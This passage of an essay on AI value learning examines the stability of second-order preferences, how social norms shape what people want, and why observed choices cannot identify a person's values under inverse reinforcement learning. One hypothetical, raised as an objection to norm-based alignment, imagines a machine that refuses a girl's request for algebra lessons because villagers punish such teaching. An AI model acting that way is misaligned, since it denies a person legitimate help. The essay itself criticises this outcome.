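In *Present Bias and Everyday Self-Control Failures*, Delaney and Lades (2015) asked 144 students and staff at the University of Stirling to reconstruct the previous day using a diary and report the desires they had felt. Of the 2,059 desires reported, 1,423 (about 70 per cent) conflicted with what the researchers call a higher-order goal. Participants tried to resist 798 of these conflicting desires, succeeding with 512 and giving in to 286. On average, each person had about ten conflicts that day, tried to resist five or six of the desires involved, and failed with two.

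A higher-order goal in this study is a long-term aim such as a healthy lifestyle, so the diaries don't measure second-order preferences. Each diary covers only one day, so they also can't show whether goals lasted. People often didn't try to resist a desire even when they knew it conflicted with a goal, as happened with 625 of the 1,423 conflicting desires. Some people may have decided that the goal mattered less just then. Others may have cared as much as ever but lacked the energy to resist. A second-order preference would be unstable in the first case but not in the second, and the diaries can't be used to distinguish them.

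In an earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues from 2012, which Grubiak and colleagues summarise, 205 people carried phones for a week and reported their desires when signalled, seven times a day. Some also reported whether other people were present. The presence of others made no significant difference to how strong a desire felt or whether it seemed to conflict with a goal. But when a desire conflicted sharply with a goal, people were more likely to try to resist it if others were around. This suggests that people's disapproval of their own desires varies less with company than their efforts to resist them do, perhaps because social norms apply more to what others can see.

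Hofmann's participants reported a conflict for 47 per cent of their desires, compared with about 70 per cent in the Stirling diaries. The studies had different participants, so the gap has several possible explanations. One is that people find their desires more troublesome the next day than at the time. If so, the smoker would express more disapproval of her craving if a machine asked her about it every morning than if it asked while she was smoking.

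### Retests of moral choices

To measure stability over time, researchers have to ask the same people the same question again. Two research groups did this for first-order preferences. Their results do not measure second-order preferences, but they give an idea of how steady people's considered answers are.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described the patients by eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years on the waiting list and the number of alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis. People could take part in up to five sessions over about two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would not remember the pairs. Of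 the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and gave usable answers in at least three sessions.

The researchers measured stability in two ways. One, response stability, is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match her most frequent answer. If she sees the pair ten times and picks Patient A eight times, she scores 0.8. Nobody can score below 0.5, and someone who tossed a coin all ten times would average about 0.62, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, compared with about 38 per cent for the coin-tosser.

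Model stability concerns a person's way of deciding and not her separate answers. For each session, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted her choices from the patients' features. They then ran the models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs and compared the predictions:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, their score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, on a scale where identical models score 1.

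Keswani and colleagues argue that the changed answers were more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often on pairs they found hard, and people who took more features into account changed theirs more often. The argument from hard pairs is weak, because the noisy-rationality rule predicts the same pattern for someone whose preferences never change. Under that rule, people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value.

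The models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which is better evidence of change. The correlation was small (−0.12) but unlikely to be due to chance, and mistakes made at a constant rate would not produce it. Something did change within two weeks, though tiredness or practice could explain part of it.

The shift varied between participants. The researchers split them at the median of each measure. The 147 who were stable on both measures came to rely more heavily on the feature they cared about most. They may have been getting tired and taking a short cut, or they may have been working out what they thought. Another 153, who were unstable on both, kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature. Models trained on one of these people's choices made wrong predictions more often, by 16 percentage points for one type of model. The choices alone did not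 reveal why anybody had changed, so they could not be used to distinguish a preference that had matured from one that was never there.

The kidney study suggests that the stability of people's answers depends on how much they have to trade off. People answered most consistently on the easiest pairs, where one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. Some second-order preferences may be similarly easy to judge. A gambler who has lost his house and wishes he had no urge to bet has little reason to want to keep the urge. A woman who wishes she were less attached to her home town, but also loves what the attachment gives her, has a harder question and would probably answer it less consistently.

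### Retests of patience

In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger ran tests a year apart, in 2007 and 2008, at a Boston centre that helps people on low and moderate incomes with their tax returns. Both times, they offered visitors the same 22 choices between $50 at a later date and a smaller sum, from $14 to $49, at an earlier one. They paid one person in ten the sum that person had chosen in one of the 22.

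About 55 per cent of people preferred $35 today to $50 in a month, but only about 40 per cent preferred $35 in six months to $50 in seven. Economists call this extra weight on the present "present bias". It somewhat resembles the smoker's conflict, because a person with present bias gives in to an impatience that she would reject when planning ahead.

The overall pattern of choices hardly changed over the two years. Among the 203 people who took part both times and whose answers were orderly enough to use, 73 per cent of individual choices were the same, with a correlation of 0.46. By the arithmetic for noise given earlier, people with completely fixed preferences and a slip rate of 16 per cent would also repeat 73 per cent of their choices. Meier and Sprenger think much of the instability may be error. People whose choices changed were no more likely than others to have had a change in income,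 employment or family. But the researchers estimated the error rate from a model of choice. They did not ask anyone the same question twice on one day, so they could not observe the rate directly.

A preference can also be inconsistent in a stable way. Someone who is impatient about today and patient about next year may show the same combination a year later. Likewise, the smoker may wish every morning that she did not want to smoke and lose that wish every evening, for years. A researcher who asked her once a year, always in the morning, would record a stable wish and miss the daily change.

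Patience with money is a poor stand-in for second-order preferences. *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports that people's attitudes to delay and risk are very stable over time and correlate with what they say about their financial decisions, but are largely unrelated to their decisions in other areas. Cheung, Tymula and Wang found only a moderate correlation between present bias for money and present bias for food among 697 Chinese high-school students, although both measures helped to predict drinking and school performance. In the Stirling study, Delaney and Lades found no link between present bias for money and the self-control problems people recorded in their diaries. Retests of broad personal values, such as how much someone cares about honesty or security, would come closer, though they would not measure second-order preferences either.

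### Two reasons to expect change

Schnellenbach (2018), in *Evolving hierarchical preferences and behavioral economic policies*, argues that the purposes and values that sit above the preferences guiding everyday choices can also change, for instance in response to experience. He adds that these purposes and values may not be coherent, because different kinds of reasoning produce different parts of them.

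Experience seems able to change a second-order preference. A retired teacher might wish he loved travelling as his wife does, take three long trips in the hope of acquiring the taste, find that travellers bore him, and stop wishing it. One could object that nothing deep has changed, because he always wanted an interesting retirement and has merely learned that travel won't provide one. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker warned in 1977 that changed preferences can too easily explain any change in behaviour. For a machine that had been booking his trips, though, it makes little difference whether his preference or his beliefs changed, because either way he no longer has the wish it was serving.

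Incoherence is harder to establish. A father might want to worry less about his grown-up daughter because worrying spoils his evenings, and also want to keep worrying because he thinks a good father would. He can't satisfy both wishes. Participants in the survey of self-control and spontaneity valued both long-term plans and occasional treats, but anyone can have both by keeping most resolutions and breaking a few. To show incoherence in Schnellenbach's sense, a researcher would need to find people who hold two second-order preferences that can't both be satisfied, and who still hold both after someone points this out.

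The psychologist Keith Stanovich gives a different reason to expect change. His paper *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008) discusses rational integration, the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for consistency between first-order and second-order preferences. Stanovich thinks a third-order judgement can help resolve conflicts between the two. He imagines a smoker called John who wishes he did not want to smoke. If John stands by this wish on reflection, he comes under more pressure to change and may join a quitting programme or avoid smoky bars. But if he finds that he cares more about smoking than about having the wish, he is unlikely to take such steps, and Stanovich suspects that the wish itself may erode over time.

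One possible example from the survey is people who wish they felt less bad about lazing around, and so disapprove of their own disapproval. Guilt is not quite a second-order preference, but it plays a similar role here. The wish to feel less of it was not unusual, with an average rating of 4.3 out of 7. If Stanovich is right, these people should feel less guilty over time.

It isn't obvious that disapproving of a second-order preference will weaken it, since a smoker can disapprove of her craving without weakening it. The best reason to think it might is that a second-order preference rests on reflection and so may give way to it, as a craving for nicotine does not. But that applies only to second-order preferences that came from reflection in the first place. A woman whose strict upbringing left her ashamed of idleness may think the shame absurd and still feel it all her life.

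The same reasoning implies that wishes people stand by should become more stable. An average over all second-order preferences would then be misleading, because it would mix wishes that are weakening with wishes that are strengthening.

### Missing measurements

The survey and the diary study asked people about conflicts in their own wants but did not follow up with them later. The kidney and money studies questioned people more than once, but about other things. A direct test would ask the same people a second-order question several times over a year or more, and would repeat it within a single day to measure slips. It would vary the wording and who was with them, and give them time to think before one of the interviews. It would also record whether they stood by the wish, to test Stanovich's prediction.

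Such a study would have to be large. Suppose one group answers a single yes-or-no question twice on the same day, and another answers it twice, a year apart. If 18 per cent of the first group and 24 per cent of the second change their answers, researchers would need more than 600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is about three times the 203 people Meier and Sprenger could follow.

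The researchers would also need to measure the first-order preference in the same people, because the case for serving higher-order preferences is partly that they are steadier than momentary wants. Cravings come and go within an hour, but over months they can be very regular. The smoker smokes on 90 evenings out of 100, so two evenings picked at random match about 82 per cent of the time, meaning she smokes on both or on neither. If her answers about her wish match less often than that, the craving is steadier than the wish.

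## How social norms shape what people want to want

The smoker's family, her doctor and most of her friends disapprove of smoking. They think she ought to want to stop, and she says she does. If that wish comes from the people around her, she may lose it when she no longer spends time with them.

A social norm is a shared expectation about what people in a given setting do or should do. Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* distinguishes descriptive norms, about what people regularly do, from injunctive norms, about what they should do. The two can conflict, as in some offices where everyone eats lunch at their desk but agrees that nobody should. In the smoker's circle they match, since hardly anyone smokes and everyone thinks that is how it should be.

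### Three routes from a norm to a wish

The norm could lead her to express her wish in three ways. The simplest is that she says it without meaning it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification: people misreport what they want because they expect others to take the truth badly. In this case the smoker is fond of her craving and tells her sister otherwise to avoid an argument. (An audience can distort what she does as well as what she says.)

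A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes may have adjusted her wants to what is available or allowed. The social theorist Jon Elster wrote about such adaptive preferences and compared them to those of the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose the smoker's landlord, her employer and her usual café all ban smoking. Because a craving she can rarely satisfy is a nuisance, she comes to feel, without deciding to, that cigarettes were never much of a pleasure and that she would be better off not wanting them.

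She may instead have internalised the norm, so that she follows it for its own sake. Etzioni, in *Social Norms*, gives the example of a butcher in an Orthodox Jewish community. He would lose his customers overnight if he tried to sell pork, but he is unlikely ever to think about that, because selling pork would be incompatible with his sense of who he is. Similarly, a smoker who has internalised the norm sees her craving as a fault, and would still see it that way if nobody else were around.

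The three cases lead to different predictions:

| | She answers anonymously | She leaves the group | Years after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| She only says it | She denies having the wish | She stops expressing it at once, unless her new friends expect it too | No trace of it |
| She has adjusted to what she can have | She expresses the wish and means it | The wish fades as smoking becomes easy again | Mostly gone |
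| She has internalised the norm | She expresses the wish and means it | She keeps the wish, even where nobody minds smoking | Still there, unless reflection or another norm has displaced it |

Etzioni predicts that people who treat a norm as an outside constraint will tend to break it when they gain by doing so and are unlikely to be caught, while people who have internalised it will tend to keep to it. After a lapse, someone who worries about other people's opinion feels shame, resents the norm and looks for ways round it, while someone who has internalised the norm feels guilt and tries to change herself. If the smoker has a secret cigarette on holiday and enjoys it without guilt, that is some evidence that she has not internalised the norm.

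These tests would be harder to interpret in practice. People who leave a group are often those who never internalised its norms, so a study of leavers would make internalisation look rarer than it is. A wish can also outlast the restrictions that first prompted it because the person has learned something. If the smoking bans forced the smoker to go without cigarettes for a month and she found that food tasted better, she might keep her wish after moving somewhere without bans.

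### Adding norms to the model of choice

The noisy-rationality rule used in IRL gives each action a single score. A norm can enter that score as a separate term:

U(x, c) = v(x) + φN(x, c).

Here x is what the person does and c is the context. v(x) is the value she would put on x if no norm applied. N(x, c) is how appropriate people consider x in that context, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), and φ is how much she cares about appropriateness. If φ is 0, she ignores norms.

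The model also applies to what people say, since speaking is an action. Suppose the smoker likes her craving and would slightly rather admit it than claim to wish it away, so v is 1 for the admission and 0 for the claim. At her sister's table, N is −1 for the admission and 1 for the claim. With φ at 1, the admission scores 0 and the claim scores 1, so she makes the claim. On an anonymous form, if N were 0 for both, she would admit that she likes the craving. Her claim at the table is preference falsification, which leaves v and φ unchanged. Adaptation would change v. Internalisation would either keep N in force even when she is alone or change v as well, and the model does not determine which.

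If researchers have enough freedom in choosing N, the model could explain any behaviour. It is useful only if they can measure N separately from the choices they want to explain.

### Measuring appropriateness

Krupka and Weber did this for the dictator game, in which one person decides alone how to divide money with a stranger. In the standard version, the decider starts with $10, the stranger starts with nothing, and the decider may give away any whole number of dollars. In the "bully" version, each starts with $5, and the decider may give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same final divisions.

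To measure N, the researchers described one version to each of 199 people and asked them to rate every possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Raters earned an extra $5 or $10 if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common rating in their session. They therefore had a reason to report what they thought others considered appropriate, and not their own opinion. Krupka and Weber scored the four answers at −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and took averages, some of which were:

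| Final division (decider, stranger) | Average rating, standard version | Average rating, bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

People considered it worse to end up with $8 by taking $3 than by giving only $2. A separate group of 106 deciders then played one version or the other in private for real money. Excluding nine who gave away more than half, 17 per cent split the money equally in the standard version and 37 per cent in the bully version.

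Krupka and Weber fitted the model to these decisions using a noisy choice rule like those in IRL. They estimated a weight of 0.656 for each dollar and 1.858 for each unit of appropriateness. A very appropriate action is two units above a very inappropriate one, so people would give up 2 × 1.858 / 0.656, or $5.66, to choose it instead.

On these estimates, a norm can change behaviour while the person's concerns stay the same. Keeping $8 instead of splitting equally brings an extra $3, which is worth 1.97. In the standard version, the equal split is 1.31 units more appropriate, which is worth 2.43. That gives it a net advantage of 0.47, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. In the bully version, the difference in appropriateness is 1.60 units, worth 2.97, and the odds rise to about 2.7 to 1. A machine that inferred preferences from the final sums alone would classify the deciders in the bully version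 as more generous people.

Generosity explains an earlier experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber even less well. They let deciders skip the game and keep $10, in which case the stranger never learned about the game. Average sharing fell by about half. Krupka and Weber's raters gave skipping the game an average of −0.07, compared with −0.80 for keeping all $10 in the standard game, although both leave the decider with $10. The estimated price of appropriateness in this experiment was $5.68, almost exactly the earlier figure. In a third experiment it was only $2.67, but that estimate is imprecise because there were only 70 participants.

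Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) tested whether people see a norm differently when their own money is at stake. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, a follow-up with the same main title, they gave the rating task separately to deciders, recipients and uninvolved third parties, and found that the norms were stable across the three groups.

The method measures what people believe the shared view to be, a limitation that matters more for higher-order preferences. Suppose everyone in a town privately finds the ban on Sunday trading silly but assumes that everyone else supports it. They would all earn the bonus by rating Sunday trading as inappropriate, and the researchers would record a norm that nobody endorses.

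### Measuring sensitivity to norms

Researchers can measure φ, a person's sensitivity to norms, by testing whether they follow a rule that serves no other purpose. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's *Norms Make Preferences Social* introduced a paid task for this and related the results to how people played four games, including the dictator game. Their 2018 paper, *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*, simplified the task. Participants choose between two actions and are told that the rule is to take the one that costs them money. People in five countries made similar choices, and those who followed the rule were also more likely to follow the norm in dictator games.

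*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) is the largest study of this kind, with 14,034 participants, most of them online. In the basic task, each participant moved a circle across a screen with a red traffic light in its path. A starting sum of 20 units shrank by one every second. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait for green, but nothing stopped anyone from crossing on red. Waiting cost people about half of what they could have earned, nobody was watching, and crossing harmed no one. Even so, 70 per cent waited. The share was 58 per cent among people who first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost them.

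Gächter and colleagues also asked some participants what they would do at different levels of disapproval. 35 per cent would wait if no more than a fifth of other people disapproved of crossing on red, rising to 56 per cent if more than four fifths disapproved. When the researchers combined this experiment with a later one, about 22 per cent of people waited whatever others thought, and 23 per cent waited whatever others did. These people are the most likely to have internalised something, though it may be a general habit of following instructions rather than a particular norm.

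The results complicate the test of asking people anonymously, because many participants made their behaviour depend on what others would think even though they were alone and anonymous. In a separate group of 99 raters, nearly 80 per cent judged that most people would find waiting very socially appropriate. So anonymity doesn't reduce N to 0, although the example of the anonymous form assumed that it did. In *Why do people follow social norms?*, Gross and Vostroknutov review several explanations of why people keep to norms in private, including internalisation, concern for one's self-image, and learning from what others do or believe. If the smoker writes on an anonymous form that she wishes she did not want to smoke, she may be trying to think well of herself, even though she is not trying to please her sister.

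Sensitivity to rules seems fairly steady over short periods. Gächter and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same people did a similar task twice, a month apart. In the first round 60.8 per cent followed the rule, and in the second 62.2 per cent did. Individual tendencies were stable too. But seeing others break a rule makes people less likely to follow it. In a version of the traffic-light task, 77 per cent waited when they saw nobody else, compared with 55 per cent after seeing six others cross on red. People who had watched others break the rule were also more likely to break it afterwards, when they were alone again.

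None of these experiments measures whether people are glad to be so sensitive to norms. In the model, that would be a preference about φ. Of two people who mow their lawns every Saturday because of the neighbours, one may wish he cared less about what they think, and the other may be proud of caring.

### The second-largest slice of cake

A dinner guest prefers more cake to less. Her host offers a small, a medium and a large slice, and she takes the medium one because taking the largest would look greedy. At another party, only a medium and a small slice are left, and she takes the small one for the same reason, reversing her earlier choice between those two sizes.

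The model fits both choices, although no single ranking of the slices does. Let v be 3 for the large slice, 2 for the medium and 1 for the small. In company, N is −1 for the largest slice on the plate and 1 for any other, and φ is 1.

| Occasion | Large | Medium | Small | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party with three slices | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Medium |
| Party with two slices | | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Small |
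| Alone at home, with no norm | 3 | 2 | 1 | Large |

Her taste in cake is the same on all three occasions. Any φ above 0.5 would produce the same choices.

The essay *Learning (meta-)preferences* uses a guest like her to argue that an AI system may have to consider preferences above the second order. Many people want their choice between two options not to depend on a third option they don't take. The essay shows why with a story about Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie rather than blueberry, hears there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. The guest also violates this principle, but for a good reason. According to the essay, she has a third-order preference that favours her choice of cake over her second-order preference for being consistent.

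A simpler description is that she is choosing between acts, such as taking the largest slice on offer, and not just between amounts of cake. Her ranking of acts is consistent, so we don't need a third-order preference to resolve a conflict. On either description, a machine that didn't know about the norm would mistake her choice for an error and give her the largest slice.

She also endorses what she does, because she regards her φ as good manners, but her choices don't show this. Another guest with the same scores might make the same choices and hate himself for it, because he regards his φ as timidity and wishes he had the nerve to take the slice he wants.

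### Changed circumstances and changed wants

A norm can affect what people want even if they don't care about it for its own sake. Economists distinguish deep preferences, for the things a person ultimately cares about, from reduced-form preferences, which describe how she ranks things given the society she lives in. For example, a clerk might care about promotion but not at all about golf. In a town where managers promote the people they play golf with, he plays every Sunday and sincerely wishes he enjoyed it. In a town where promotion didn't depend on golf, he would have the same deep preferences but would never play.

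The smoker's wish could be of this kind. If smokers in her circle get fewer invitations, she may sincerely wish to lose her craving because she wants company. She would still report the wish anonymously, and she would drop it if she moved to a city where everyone smokes. Both would also be true if her wish were an adaptive preference, so those tests can't distinguish the two cases. Asking her why she has the wish might distinguish them. The clerk can explain that he wants to like golf for the sake of his career, whereas the fox believes that the grapes are sour.

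Field studies suggest that a change in people's surroundings can also have a lasting effect on how they think. Beaman and colleagues (2009) found that exposure to female village leaders changed villagers' attitudes towards gender roles. La Ferrara and colleagues (2012) found that birth rates fell after exposure to television serials with strong, independent female characters. Jensen (2012) found that parents' preferences changed after exposure to job opportunities that stressed women's autonomy and education.

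These studies are about attitudes and behaviour more than second-order preferences. Births could fall because women came to want fewer children, or because they had wanted fewer all along and now felt free to act on it, in which case N changed and v did not. In either case, we still would not know whether any of them had wished to want a smaller family.

### Does a social origin make a wish less her own?

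The machine should not ignore the smoker's wish as not her own just because norms shaped it. Her craving has a social origin too if, say, she took up smoking at nineteen because her friends smoked. A machine that ignored preferences with social origins would then have to ignore both the wish and the craving, and would have nothing left to act on.

The argument needs a further premise about which origins disqualify a preference. Procedural (or historical) accounts of autonomy supply one, since they consider how a preference arose. Alfred Mele gives the example of two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because, over many years, she has come to value philosophy above everything else. Beth had other interests until her dean had her brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. An account like Frankfurt's would treat them alike because both now endorse their devotion to work, but Mele thinks the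 difference in their histories matters.

John Christman's version depends on whether the person would accept the process that produced her desire. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if she did not resist its development when she could see how it was coming about, or would not have resisted had she seen it, provided that nothing impaired her ability to reflect. Etzioni's butcher could pass this test, since he may know that his upbringing gave him his aversion to selling pork and be grateful for it. Beth would presumably have resisted. The smoker would pass if she realised that her wish came from her sister's remarks and thought that her sister had a point, but she would fail if she looked back and decided that her sister had bullied her into it.

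The usual reply to historical accounts is that every preference has a social origin. Nobody chooses their first language or their first ideas of decent behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some social influence is merely instrumental, as when someone follows a norm because it is convenient, but that other people can also be part of what a preference is about. Their examples include a parent's concern for a child and a feminist's desire to uphold a norm of equality. Having learned that desire from other feminists doesn't seem to make it any less her own.

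This reply refutes the claim that any social origin disqualifies a preference, but not Christman's test, which rules out only some origins. It also points to a difficulty with the test, because a person's upbringing shapes the standards by which she judges that upbringing. A woman whose parents taught her that women should not want careers may feel only gratitude when she looks back on their teaching.

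People may also accept an arbitrary influence once they know about it. In an experiment that Halpern and colleagues published in 2013, terminally ill patients filled in one of three forms to choose between comfort care and treatment to extend their lives. When comfort care was already ticked, 77 per cent chose it, compared with 66 per cent when neither option was ticked and 43 per cent when life extension was ticked. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the forms at random, and let everyone choose again. Only 2 of 132 patients changed their answer. The rest may have come to endorse their choice by then, or they may have had no firm view and found it easier to leave the form alone. Keeping a choice after learning what influenced it is therefore weak evidence of endorsing it.

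A more demanding standard would also depend on what alternatives the person had. Has the smoker met people who smoke contentedly, as well as people who disapprove? Could she say she likes her craving without losing her friends? If so, the norm's influence on her wish is no more reason to discount it than a teacher's influence is to discount a pupil's love of chemistry. The same questions should apply to preferences that onlookers like. As the reversed heroin case suggests, people readily accept a desire as someone's own when they approve of it, and may not think to ask where it came from.

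### Learning norms instead of preferences

If norms shape preferences this much, an AI system could perhaps learn the norms directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor target for alignment because they change over time and conflict across contexts. They would instead align each system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who respects the user's values, does not manipulate the user, and may refuse to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree more easily on such standards than on how to weigh everyone's preferences against each other. An AI system would also have less to learn than if it were aligned with those preferences.

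Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, put more weight on the norms that communities already have. They think societies work despite deep disagreements because people share ways of resolving conflict, including a sense of what is appropriate where. For example, an assistant that helps write comedy should talk differently from one that handles customers' complaints. They call a behaviour normative when a community's conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. Some norms can be written down as rules, but others, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, can't, even though people agree on when somebody has got it wrong.

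Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, wants AI systems to learn how a community decides what is acceptable, as well as its current norms. She calls this ability normative competence. People have it, and can work out the rules of an unfamiliar society by watching. Her laboratory is studying whether AI agents are better at this when they pay particular attention to what others punish. The agents would also have to learn "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare but, she argues, help to hold a group's system of norms together. Most of Gächter's participants obeyed a rule of this kind when they waited at a traffic light on an otherwise empty screen.

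It is unclear how this applies to the smoker's grocery list, because people expect an assistant to buy what they ask for, but they also expect someone who cares about them not to encourage their smoking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant recognises that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. To act on that, the machine would have to find out what the smoker values, so learning the norms would not be enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system would still need to learn each user's preferences, and that the norms would govern how it used them.

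A more serious objection is that norms can be unjust. Suppose girls in a village leave school at twelve, and the villagers shun anyone who teaches them for longer. A machine that has learned what is acceptable from what the villagers punish will refuse a thirteen-year-old girl who asks it for algebra lessons. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm.

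Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the standards must be fair, and that people should be able to justify them to everyone affected. That may mean giving extra weight, or even a veto, to those with most to lose. The girl could then object to the norm about schooling, and the system would not enforce it. Where people haven't reached an agreement, the system could follow the norms they would agree to. But to work out what the girl would agree to, it would need to know what she wants, and probably what she would want if she knew more about the alternatives.

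Hadfield stresses that norms change and that AI systems should adapt when they do. This helps the girl only after the norm has changed. Norms often change because somebody breaks them first, and a system that adapts only to the majority works against dissenters until most people agree with them. The villagers in the field study changed their attitudes after women had led their villages. A machine that had learned the older attitudes might have advised those women not to stand for election.

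Negotiation also relies on people saying what they want. If the girl tells a village meeting that she is content to leave school, she may be afraid of her uncle, have stopped hoping for anything else, or sincerely believe that girls should not study. The villagers would have to find out which before they could count her as agreeing.

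## Why choices alone do not identify a person's values

A machine could try to avoid relying on what people say by learning only from what they do. The smoker may tell her sister one thing and her friends another, but on any given evening she either smoked or she didn't. But her choices depend both on what she values and on how she turns those values into actions, and the machine observes only the choices.

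A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would fix it uniquely. The share of evenings on which a person smokes is identifiable, because a longer record gives a better estimate. Her choices alone do not identify her reward function, although some of the ambiguity is harmless and observing her in more situations removes some of it.

### Ambiguity that is harmless or removable

Adding the same number to all the smoker's scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which option she ranks higher. If the machine doubles her scores for cigarettes, money and sleep, it will still make the same purchases for her. The scale would matter only if the machine had to weigh her wants against somebody else's.

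Other ambiguities can matter but can be resolved by observing choices in a different situation. A man who cycles to the same café every Saturday may enjoy the ride, the coffee or both. As long as he always has coffee after the ride, an observer can't tell which from his choices, but could find out by watching what he does when the café is closed for repairs.

A more general ambiguity affects anyone who plans ahead. An observer can replace a reward function R with

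R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here s is the person's situation, a is the action and s′ is the situation that follows. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person gives to the next step compared with the present one, and h is any function that assigns a number to each situation. The change works like a toll system that pays people when they enter a place and charges them when they leave. Over a whole journey the payments cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting point, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

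Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity remains when the observer knows the planner. Under the noisy-rationality rule, the reward functions that fit a policy differ only by tolls of this kind and by how they spread an action's reward over its possible outcomes. They all rank every policy in the same order, so a machine can safely use any of them in the environment where it learned them. That safety is not guaranteed in a different environment. Even if only one action in one situation works differently, some of the reward functions that fitted equally well are as far apart as Skalse and Abate's measure allows. For example, a machine that had inferred that the cyclist loves cycling would plan him a long ride on a Saturday when the café was shut.

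More observation can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing choices in two environments is enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between the two. But the proof assumes that the observer already knows the planner.

### Three explanations of the same evenings

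Without that knowledge, at least three explanations fit the smoker's record:

| Explanation | Value of smoking minus value of abstaining (ΔR) | Planner | Chance that she smokes | What would serve her values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 2.2 | Noisily rational, β = 1 | 90% | Buying cigarettes |
| Craving | −1 | Noisily rational, β = 1, but a craving adds 3.2 to the pull of smoking | 90% | Leaving them off the list |
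| Contrariness | −2.2 | Tends to do the opposite of what she wants, β = −1 | 90% | Leaving them off the list |

The pull towards smoking is 2.2 in every row, since −1 + 3.2 and −1 × −2.2 both equal 2.2. The three explanations therefore give the same probability to any sequence of evenings. If the machine initially assigns 60 per cent to taste, 30 per cent to craving and 10 per cent to contrariness, those probabilities will be the same after 100 evenings and after 100,000. Its earlier odds of 9⁸⁰ to 1 that she values smoking depended on both hypotheses having the same planner.

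*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) offers some independent support for the craving explanation. It cites research showing that wanting and liking depend on different brain processes, and that an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. A person may therefore want a cigarette much more than she likes it.

People sometimes reliably choose what they don't want. Sotala describes a test in which children point to one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will get the other one. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and so end up with two. A machine that assumed the children usually choose what they prefer, with some random errors, would conclude that they prefer two treats to five.

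Even the taste explanation can be read in two ways. Rawat and Rust show that economists and computer scientists use almost the same formula but interpret it differently. In the economists' version, the person always picks the best option, but the observer can't see all her reasons. For example, she might have had a sore throat on the ten evenings without cigarettes. In the computer scientists' version, those evenings could be slips. A helpful machine would prevent slips, but it should leave her alone if she had good reasons.

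Watching her in new situations would rule out some explanations but not all. Suppose the price of cigarettes doubles, which takes 1 point off the value of smoking. On the taste and craving explanations, she will smoke on 77 per cent of evenings. If she is contrary but likes money, she will smoke on 96 per cent, because the higher price has made smoking an even worse choice. A fall to 77 per cent would therefore rule out that kind of contrariness, but not the possibility that she dislikes having money and does the opposite of what she wants there too. We would dismiss that possibility only because we already assume that people like money.

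A nicotine patch may not settle whether she smokes from taste or from craving. If the patch removes the craving, the craving explanation predicts that she will smoke on only 27 per cent of evenings. If she does smoke that rarely, a defender of the taste explanation can say that smoking is worth 2.2 to her when she has the craving and −1 when she doesn't. The two explanations then predict the same chance of smoking every evening, with or without the patch. They still differ on whether the craving makes smoking worthwhile for her, as thirst does with water, or makes her smoke without making it worthwhile, as a shove makes someone fall.

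### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general. Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the machine already knows a person's whole policy. It then has nothing more to learn by watching her.
2. Her policy π is the output of her planner p when applied to her reward function R, so π = p(R). Any pair of a planner and a reward function that outputs π is compatible with her behaviour.
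3. For any reward function whatsoever, some planner outputs π. One such planner ignores the reward function and outputs π every time.
4. Every reward function therefore belongs to some compatible pair, and her behaviour rules out none of them.

The proof is two lines long, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial. They see it as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. In Bayesian terms, a machine can't calculate how probable a person's behaviour is under a given reward function without probabilities for the possible planners.

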